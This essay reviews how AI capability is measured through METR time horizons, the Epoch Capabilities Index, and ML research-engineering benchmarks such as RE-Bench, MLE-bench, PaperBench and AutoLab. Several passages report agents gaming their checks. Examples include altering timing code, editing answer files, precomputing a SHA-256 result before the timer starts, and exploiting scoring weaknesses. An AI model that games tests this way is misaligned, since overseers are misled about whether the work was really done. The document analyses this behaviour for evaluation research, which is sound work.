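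METR generally holds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. For most of these models, the 80% horizon is about a sixth of the 50% horizon, a gap of about 2.6 doublings. If both horizons keep growing at METR's current doubling time of 129 days, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about eleven months after reaching 50%. The same calculation isn't possible for 95% or 99% because METR publishes no horizons at those success rates.

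An agent's 80% horizon can fall even when the agent improves, because it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, and that curve has only two adjustable parameters. If the agent starts passing a few very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon. METR has described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought".

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. Moss says METR ignores this variation, though correcting for it would delay forecasts by no more than about a year. A factor of ten seems too large. One of METR's alternative methods follows the average success rate as tasks get longer instead of fitting an S-curve, so it already includes the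 effect of the hard tasks. It gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of just over an hour, much the same as the standard curve.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes nearly the opposite complaint to Marcus's. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fixed standard of 50% or 80% may be unfair to AI. The post instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison is sensible in principle, but METR's pay scheme encouraged testers to abandon hard tasks, so its data make people look less reliable than they are.

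### Successes that were not real

A verifier can also pass work that it should have failed. For example, an agent told to make a program faster might instead alter the code that measures the time. The run is then scored as a success, so the only way to catch the problem is to review what the agent did, as METR does for suspicious runs.

According to Metavert's account of METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If a model appears to pass 60% of such tasks and 16% of those passes are false, its real success rate is about 50%. Errors of this size are especially harmful on the longest tasks, where METR has the least data and a few extra passes can add hours to a horizon.

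METR then has to decide what to do with the runs in which an agent cheated. In June 2026 the decision made an enormous difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

All three figures are flawed, and METR said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the agent could not have done those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Excluding those runs is fair only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it can do as on tasks it can't, but an agent has more reason to cheat when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures skill at fooling the verifier. For a company deciding whether to give the model unsupervised work, the lowest figure is probably the most useful,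 because work that only looks finished may be worse than no work.

Scoring mistakes can also make scores too low. In January 2026, researchers described cases in which agents lost marks for aiming for exactly the score their instructions asked for.

### Tasks of a week or more

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, which raised the ceiling on the time horizons it could measure. Citing the news site The Information, Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues say that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The models still fell short of people on tasks that call for judgement.

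A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means that horizons grow about tenfold in a year. METR had calculated a somewhat slower doubling time of 129 days from the earlier tasks, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 104 to 158 days, so the two are compatible. The update is therefore better evidence that the trend has continued than that it has sped up. The doubling must stop at some point, but it had not stopped six months after Marcus compared people who extrapolate the chart to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects this to go on until the child leaves for college.

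The time horizon of a working week is less certain than the doubling time. If METR's estimates for the new tasks are about as accurate as its earlier ones, many of them could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Errors in the horizon affect forecasts less than they used to because the doubling time is shorter. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would have moved a forecast by more than eight months at the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error moves the forecast by a little over four months.

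A change in how task length relates to difficulty would distort the figures more. If two-day and two-week tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, as 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were, time horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If difficulty instead rises steeply for tasks longer than a week, horizons could level off while the models keep improving at the same rate.

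## Do these tests measure general ability or skill at software?

Nearly all the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, but many people still read its chart as a record of general AI progress.

A score measures general capability only if performance in different fields rises and falls together. It does in people, who tend to do well or badly across tests as different as general knowledge and reaction time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean these correlations, not the number of abilities somebody has. To show how fast AI is improving, the score must also be on an interval scale, where equal steps mean equal improvement, just as one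 degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 5 degrees as at 25.

### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR investigated whether its results were specific to software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Some of these estimates were rough. For example, METR had to guess how students divide their time in a three-hour mathematics contest with 15 questions.

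Where a benchmark had results by task or difficulty level, METR fitted its usual S-shaped curve. Most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For these, METR assumed the steepness typical of its own tasks (a β of about 0.6) and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if half the tasks take people 4 minutes and half take 64 minutes, an agent with a 64-minute horizon should pass 92% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones, or 71% overall. An agent that scores 71% therefore gets a horizon of 64 minutes. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the proper figures.

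For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this range. But in visual computer use, where an agent clicks through ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing about as fast as the others, which put them about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be part of the reason, since the paper introducing OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to them. They probably don't explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of the web page as text.

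Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with one doubling in about 20 months. METR used a separate method for driving, where the time between failures is already a sensible measure.

In some fields, a time horizon was not a meaningful measure of a model's ability. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But the extra length adds hardly any difficulty, because a question about a long film may need no more steps than a question about a short clip. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, pay was also a poor guide to difficulty, since it had no significant relation to the success rate of OpenAI's o1.

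METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it looked almost entirely at fields that have benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and researchers may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

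Computer use has improved a great deal since then. In spring 2025, according to Epoch AI, the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, whose tasks take people a median of about two minutes. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These figures can't be used to calculate a new time horizon, because the test has changed and the minutes measure the agent's time rather than a person's. They do suggest that computer use was lagging but still improving.

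### "Where is my ten minute AGI?"

Soon after METR published its first time horizons, Epoch AI asked in an essay why people were still doing so much short work themselves. Most emails take less than an hour to write, so an AI that could do most one-hour tasks should have taken over writing them.

Part of Epoch AI's answer is that a time horizon is specific to the field in which it was measured. A similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but the example shows that a long horizon in one field can mean little in others. In its essay, Epoch AI also points to poor reliability, the weakness that Marcus stresses.

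Missing context may matter even more. The essay describes real emails that AI couldn't answer because it lacked the necessary information, even though the writing itself was the easier part. To reply to a message about a possible job, the AI needed to know whether the recipient was interested and when they were free. To follow up on a project, it needed to know what people had said in an earlier conversation. Epoch AI still took METR's doubling time seriously as evidence of exponential progress on software benchmarks, but put less weight on the time horizon itself.

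### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at a broader measure, combining 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026 (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and was designed to compare models that had never taken the same test. The paper's data covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks.

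Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but it doesn't use human completion times. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from the scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we can call 130. Model B scores 73% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability 10 points higher, at 140. B then scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 150. Model A has never taken the harder benchmark, but the formula predicts that it would score about 12%. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and α values for all the models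 and benchmarks at once.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra entered the data:

| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (121–130) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157 (155–160) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 (159–164) |
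| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 (159–165) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 (159–165) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 (159–166) |

The top four are too close together to rank with any confidence.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. Some of this correlation arises because models improve over time. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at nearly everything, so nearly any two benchmarks that include both will rank them in the same order.

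Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores, with every weight positive, accounts for about half the variation among models. The sum that accounts for the next largest share separates models that are good at agent tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models are at the agent end, probably because Anthropic trained them for agent tasks.

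The common factor may reflect one underlying ability that improves everything, or AI companies may be working on many separate abilities at once because their customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if the abilities are separate, a skill that no company pays to train could stay weak for a long time. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities.

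### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any existing measure of AI has this property. A model with a higher score is probably better, but the score doesn't show how much better, just as a student who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4.

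The shape of the curve used in the index determines how many units a gain in benchmark score counts as. On a benchmark with an α of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves fit the data about as well and would give different unit counts for the same gains. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, since the overall picture would hardly change.

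The bigger problem is that researchers keep adding benchmarks designed for the latest models. The best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year before September 2024 and by 14 a year afterwards. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would fit the same data.

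Measuring progress in hours leads to odd conclusions, even though hours look like a more natural unit. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every extra minute were an equal improvement, that one upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder, so exponential growth in horizons could come from steady growth in ability.

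This would explain why the index rises in a straight line while horizons grow exponentially. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's own figure. One commenter on Lewis's essay replied that the two measures express the same thing in different units, and Lewis largely agrees. If so, neither can prove that AI progress is "really" linear or exponential.

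### Can an imperfect scale still forecast?

If progress on some scale has followed a straight line for long enough, extending the line gives a date for the next score, even if the scale's steps are unequal and its units mean nothing. Lewis accepts this kind of extrapolation but points out that somebody still has to show why the score at the end of the line matters.

In October 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on the index's original scale, or about 13 points on the current one. The highest score was then 150.3, for GPT-5 Pro. Eleven months later it was 162.5, a gain of 12 points, in line with that estimate.

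Extending the old trend of 6 points a year from September 2024 would have predicted a top score of about 145 by September 2026, more than 17 points too low. Epoch AI's current trend line reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for a model that sets a new record. A stable trend is good evidence about the next year or so, unless another development as important as reasoning models comes along.

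### How much generality does research engineering need?

METR (2026) describes its original tasks as designed to capture skills for research or software engineering. Their narrowness is a much smaller problem here than in a forecast for the whole economy, because research engineers don't need to play chess or drive. AI companies also have strong reasons to train models for this work, so it is less important whether general ability is one thing or many.

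Broad ability and software ability are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues found that their combined benchmark score predicted METR's time horizons on software tasks well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The median for single benchmarks was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software engineering, did worse than guessing the average. The combined score may have done better just because a broad index is less noisy.

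Research engineering includes some work outside software, such as reading graphs and explaining delays to a manager. METR notes that the date of full automation depends on the last skills to be automated. The growth rate of the slowest necessary skill matters far more than the size of its gap today. If a necessary skill has a horizon 50 times shorter than coding's, it is about 5.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, it would reach today's coding horizon in under two years. At the 20 months per doubling that METR found for self-driving, it would take more than nine years.

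Agents can work around some of their weaknesses. An agent that misreads a graph can often use the underlying numbers instead, and one that clicks badly can use a command line. Missing context is harder to work around. A manager's request to raise a score from 75% to 80% has the same problem as Epoch AI's emails, because a good answer depends on what the team has already tried and why it wants the higher score.

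## How do agents compare with experts at machine-learning research engineering?

Some benchmarks test research engineering directly, on tasks that take skilled people from a few hours to several weeks. They use three main designs. In the first, an agent must raise the score of a program that works but performs poorly. In the second, it enters a data-science competition that people have already finished. In the third, it must reproduce the results of a published paper without seeing the original code.

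### Raising a score: RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven open-ended problems, including the one with the scrambled table of token representations. Others involve writing custom GPU programs. On most of the problems, the agent can call a function that measures exactly how good its current solution is.

METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research engineering problems. Given two hours, the 2024 agents scored higher than the experts, but the experts scored higher when both had more time.

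The experts have since lost that lead, at least over a working day. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a web page based on METR's published run logs, lists a pass rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pass mark is the experts' average score after about eight hours, so these figures don't show how agents compare with experts who have several days. The benchmark also has only seven problems, which is a small sample.

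Letting agents check their score at any time also encourages cheating. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) reports that agents on RE-Bench have tried to alter the files that hold the correct answers, or to manipulate the numerical precision of the calculation, instead of solving the problem.

### Entering competitions: MLE-bench

On the website Kaggle, people compete to build the model that best predicts something from a set of data, such as how fast the molecules in an mRNA vaccine will break down. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into a benchmark. The agent gets each competition's description and data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU to submit a file of predictions. It can check that the file is in the right format, but it doesn't see its score.

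A program then scores the predictions and finds where they would have ranked among the original competitors. Medals are awarded by Kaggle's usual rules, which depend on the number of teams. For example, bronze requires finishing in the top 10% when there are at least 1,000 teams, but only the top 40% when there are fewer than 250. The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal.

OpenAI's o1-preview did best in the original tests, winning medals in 16.9% of competitions, or 34.1% with eight tries at each. Agents did well where a standard approach was enough, but they were bad at debugging and recovering from mistakes. They also managed resources poorly, and some ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory and ended the run. Giving GPT-4o a second GPU made little difference, and the researchers found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

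The comparison with people is rough. Human competitors often had weeks to work on a competition, but many used older techniques than the agents had. The winning solutions are also public, so a model may have learned them in training. Chan and colleagues tested for this by rewriting every description to make the competition hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals, which suggests that memory was not helping it much, though it could still help later models.

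Much of the recent work uses MLE-Bench Lite, the benchmark's 22 easiest competitions. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each in under two hours, excluding model training time. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the best agent won medals in 82% of these competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven competitions chosen from the same 22, with one attempt at each. Agents have improved a lot since 2024, but much of the apparent jump from 17% to 82% comes from dropping the 53 harder competitions.

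### Reproducing a paper: PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent reads a paper, along with some clarifications from its authors, and writes all the code needed to repeat the experiments. It can search the web but may not look at the authors' code. The testers then run the agent's code on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

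Each paper has a marking scheme for grading replications, written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. Some check that the right code exists, some that it ran, and some that the results agree with the paper's. The criteria form a tree, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the branches below it. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with a weight of 3 and a smaller one with a weight of 1. An agent that meets half the criteria for the main experiment and all of them for the smaller one scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

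Marking one attempt can take a human expert tens of hours, so a language model does it instead, at about $66 per attempt. On attempts that people had also marked, the model scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Most of the other models stopped early, saying they had finished or met a problem they couldn't solve. With a harness that kept agents from stopping early and told them to work in small steps, o1 improved from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude got worse. On a variant that grades the code without running it, o1 scored 43.4%. It could often write code that looked right, but had much more trouble reproducing the paper's results with it. The agents' finished programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the limit was 12 hours.

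For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues hired eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Between them, they made three separate attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper carried on. On the three papers with a full set of results, these people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it uses the best of their three attempts but the agent's average.

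As on RE-Bench, the agent started faster than the experts. o1 wrote a lot of code in its first hour and then hardly improved. The experts produced little in their first hours but overtook it after about a day.

By 2026 the best score in Chen and colleagues' tests was 33.7%, for a system based on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. They used a newer model for marking, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. Still, agents have come less close to the experts on PaperBench than on the other two benchmarks.

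### AutoLab

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve something that already works, using 36 tasks taken from problems that researchers and engineers had met in their own jobs. Fifteen involve speeding up ordinary software, such as a program that sorts numbers or encrypts data. Ten are puzzles. Four involve writing fast GPU programs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The remaining seven involve developing models and are the closest to research engineering. In one, the agent has eight hours to choose up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000, so that a small language model trained on them gets better at following instructions.

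The agent starts with a correct but deliberately inefficient solution, a script for testing its own changes, and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. It never sees the reference solution, which a human expert wrote. At the end, a verifier tests the agent's work on unseen inputs. The verifier gives no marks for a fast program with wrong answers, or for any run in which the agent changed a protected file. While building the benchmark, Xu and colleagues told an agent to look for ways to cheat, and repaired or removed the tasks where it succeeded.

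One of the two-hour tasks is to speed up attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate each token to the others. With 4,096 tokens, comparing each one with every other produces a table of nearly 17 million numbers. The agent has to write a C program that works through this table in small blocks without ever storing all of it. The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds, and the reference solution takes 100.

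Halving the time is about as good an achievement from 200 milliseconds as from 700, so the score is logarithmic:

score = ½ × log(b / x) / log(b / r)

Here b is the time of the starting program, r the time of the reference, and x the time of the agent's program. The verifier cuts off scores below 0 and above 1. These are the scores for some possible times:

| Time | Speed-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
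| 750 milliseconds (starting program) | none | 0 |
| 300 milliseconds | 2.5 times | 0.23 |
| 100 milliseconds (reference) | 7.5 times | 0.50 |
| 50 milliseconds | 15 times | 0.67 |
| 18 milliseconds | 42 times | 0.93 |

In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds. It changed the program, timed it, and decided what to try next, repeating this loop 44 times in about 40 minutes. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 also beat the reference, but got stuck between 50 and 80 milliseconds. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent most of its two hours reasoning between steps and ran out of time with a program worse than its best. Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a better version because it wrongly decided that version broke the rules. Grok 4.20 tested its program once and stopped.

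Xu and colleagues ran 17 models three times on every task, all in the same harness. These are the average scores for five of them:

| Model | All tasks | Model development | Ordinary software | Puzzles | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
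| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The overall average is hard to interpret, because the same score means different things on different tasks. On the speed tasks, matching the human reference earns 0.5. On the model-development tasks, which use a plain linear scale, it earns 1. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Opus 4.6 averaged more than 0.5 on 11 of the 15 ordinary software tasks, so it usually beat the expert's program there. On the CUDA tasks it managed this only once in four. On the seven model-development tasks, no model matched the reference in all three of its runs. Agents were therefore already better than the references at much of the speed work, but less dependable at developing models. (AutoLab has no timed human baseline, so it can't show how long an expert would need to do as well.)

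About a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models scored zero. Many agents judged time poorly. Some kept working until the limit and never submitted anything, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after a few tries, with most of their time left. Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicted the final score better than the quality of an agent's first attempt did.

Newer models still differ widely in how much of the allowed time they use. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), which also scores agents on how far they improve on a baseline, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the time limit on average, Claude Fable 5.1 used 65%, and Inkling used 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at 54.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 44.2%. Taking the best of eight attempts at each task raised the strongest models' scores by 14 to 18 percentage points, so the result of any one run still depends a good deal on luck.

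### What happens during a run

Two agents can get the same final score in very different ways. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this by running seven models three times on each of AutoLab's 36 tasks. The 756 runs cost roughly $100,000. Every agent had to save each version of its work and keep a journal of its experiments.

Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 0.739. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when Li and colleagues averaged the three runs, but only 0.122 when they took the best run for each task. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not in every run.

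Li and colleagues calculated three more scores from the saved versions. "Framing" is high if the agent finds a strong solution early in the run. "Execution" measures how reliably its changes produce a program that runs and gives correct results. "Feedback" measures whether the agent keeps its best result to the end and how well it recovers after a change that worsens its result.

| Model | Final score | Framing | Execution | Feedback |
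|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

Every model scored high on execution, so choosing what to try is now harder on these tasks than writing code that works. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended up with similar scores, but the first version Gemini tested reached 84% of its best result, and it tested only two or three versions per run. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best and tested about ten. Gemini's higher feedback score is less impressive than it looks because an agent that tests so few versions has few setbacks to recover from.

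Of the four categories, model development had the highest execution score (0.985) and the lowest feedback score (0.743). Agents' changes to a training program nearly always ran, but agents had trouble keeping their improvements. This fits Hugging Face's experience with SmolLM3, where the serious faults were in code that ran without errors.

### Do agents use what they have learned?

Li and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether experience helps. To test the effect of experience within a task, they stopped each run near the middle and continued it in two ways. In one, the agent carried on as usual, and in the other, it restarted with the same program but without its memory, notes or code comments. They then compared the next version of the program that each produced.

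For six of the seven models, the agent did better on average with its memory than without it. The gain was 0.145 for LongCat-2.0 but only 0.036 for Opus 4.7, perhaps because Opus can find a good next step just by looking at the program. Memory stopped agents from repeating failed experiments, but it sometimes made them stick to a wrong conclusion.

Experience from a different task helped less reliably. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from one of its own best runs, then attempted other tasks in the same category with and without that file. Across 19 tasks, the lessons raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 0.093 and GPT-5.5's by 0.063. Opus 4.7's average barely changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly general advice to check the rules, test the work and undo bad changes. None of its runs with the lessons scored zero, compared with 13 of 57 without them.

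More specific lessons could do harm. Opus spent six rounds trying to speed up a text-comparison program by storing earlier answers. This had worked on another task, but here almost every question was new. Gemini had learned a way to cheat, which it used when asked to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Its program calculated the fingerprint during the warm-up, before the clock started, and returned it during the timed test. Gemini's best score on the task rose by 0.62, though its program was no faster at SHA-256 than before.

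### Optimisers or researchers?

To find out how original the agents' work was, Li and colleagues took the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in total. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into categories, and people reviewed all those it labelled as new approaches.

Only three solutions still counted as new after the review. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frames of a video from how the pixels were moving. The method's parts were familiar, but using them for this task was new. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several established techniques. Another 16, about five times the number of new solutions, exploited weaknesses in the scoring despite AutoLab's safeguards. GPT-5.5 produced half of those 16.

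Li and colleagues conclude that current agents are more like engineering optimisers than independent researchers. That seems right for these runs, but the tasks give little opportunity for invention. AutoLab's designers describe about half of them as classic problems with well-known techniques. An engineer who made a program 40 times faster with a textbook method would have done such a task well.

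### How much does the harness matter?

The original MLE-bench tests showed how much the harness can change a model's score. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses. The model often quit within minutes in the general-purpose harnesses, while AIDE repeatedly prompted it to improve its score.

Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate harness called AiScientist. A coordinating agent decides what to do next and hands the work to specialists, which are copies of the model with separate instructions. One reads the paper, another puts the tasks in order, and others write the code and run the experiments. They share files containing their plans, results and diagnoses of failures. The coordinator sees only short summaries and an index, and each specialist opens the files it needs. A specialist that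 starts in hour 20 can therefore find out what went wrong in hour 3, even though those details no longer fit in any agent's working memory.

The table compares AiScientist with other harnesses, all running GLM-5. The last row instead gives results for a stronger model, GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex harness.

| Harness | Model | PaperBench score | Medals on MLE-Bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench's basic harness | GLM-5 | 22.6% | not run |
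| PaperBench's harness without early stopping | GLM-5 | 22.4% | not run |
| AIDE | GLM-5 | not run | 34.8% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | GLM-5 | not run | 65.2% |
| AiScientist without the shared files | GLM-5 | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% | 81.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | 68.2% |

Changing the harness while keeping the same model more than doubled the share of medals. It also put GLM-5 ahead of GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks. On PaperBench, AiScientist cost $12.20 per paper, compared with $54.90 for the harness without early stopping, so the extra points did not come only from working longer. Without the shared files, AiScientist still submitted valid predictions and won about as many bronze medals, but it lost many of its silver and gold medals. The files seem to matter most late in a run, when the agent has to build on many earlier experiments.

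Xu and colleagues found even larger swings in score when they tried four models in three harnesses on 25 of AutoLab's tasks. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one harness and 0.64 in another, whose instructions they had rewritten to discourage early stopping. On the full benchmark, Kimi K2.6 scored only 0.06 higher than its predecessor. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-5.4 first of the four in the first harness and Kimi first in the second.

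Li and colleagues found much smaller differences when they ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code (Anthropic's harness), in the harness from each model's developer, and in the open-source OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in every harness, and no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035. Changing the harness mainly made the weaker runs more consistent, raising Kimi's average by up to 0.055.

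The two results are probably compatible. Li and colleagues compared only harnesses that are full coding tools and help an agent keep track of a long job, whereas Xu and colleagues included a very light harness and one that pushed the agent to continue. A good harness seems to make up for specific weaknesses in a model, such as giving up early or losing track of old results. Once several harnesses do this well, the choice between them matters less.

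Comparing scores from different studies is therefore risky, even on the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.50 on AutoLab in Xu and colleagues' tests and 0.65 in Li and colleagues', which used a different harness and asked the model to keep a journal. A low score in a simple harness may greatly underestimate what a company could get from the same model with a few weeks of engineering.

### Which parts of the job do these tests cover?

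All three designs test the central phases of Epoch AI's task list: building, running and analysing. They differ in what the agent gets ready-made.

| Part of the work | Improving a program (RE-Bench, AutoLab) | Competitions (MLE-bench) | Reproducing a paper (PaperBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Defining success | Supplied, usually with a score the agent can check | Supplied, but the agent has to estimate its own score | The agent infers it from the paper |
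| Finding the method | Left to the agent | Left to the agent | Supplied by the paper, with gaps |
| Getting the data | Mostly supplied | Supplied, clean and documented | Left to the agent |
| Writing the first working version | Usually supplied | Left to the agent | Left to the agent |
| Running and debugging experiments | Left to the agent | Left to the agent | Left to the agent |

PaperBench leaves the most engineering to the agent, which may partly explain why its scores are lowest. But the agent doesn't need a research idea, because the paper it replicates supplies one that is already known to work. In the other two designs, the agent has to find its own method but has a clear number to improve. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI research may not begin with a clear problem statement, and that researchers also have to work out which data and measurements to use.

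The starting programs in AutoLab are slow but correct, so its tasks don't test whether an agent would suspect a hidden fault. An engineer who inherits somebody else's training code can't assume it is correct, because it may contain a fault like the one in SmolLM3's random numbers.

The experiments are also small. MLE-bench and AutoLab give the agent at most one GPU and one day, so a bad decision wastes far less computing time than it would in a full training run like SmolLM3's. AutoLab uses small models and short training runs so that an agent can try several ideas within the time limit. This is good for measuring persistence, but the agent is under much less pressure to choose the right experiment than it would be if it had only enough computing power for one.

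## Up to what budget is an agent cheaper than a human researcher?

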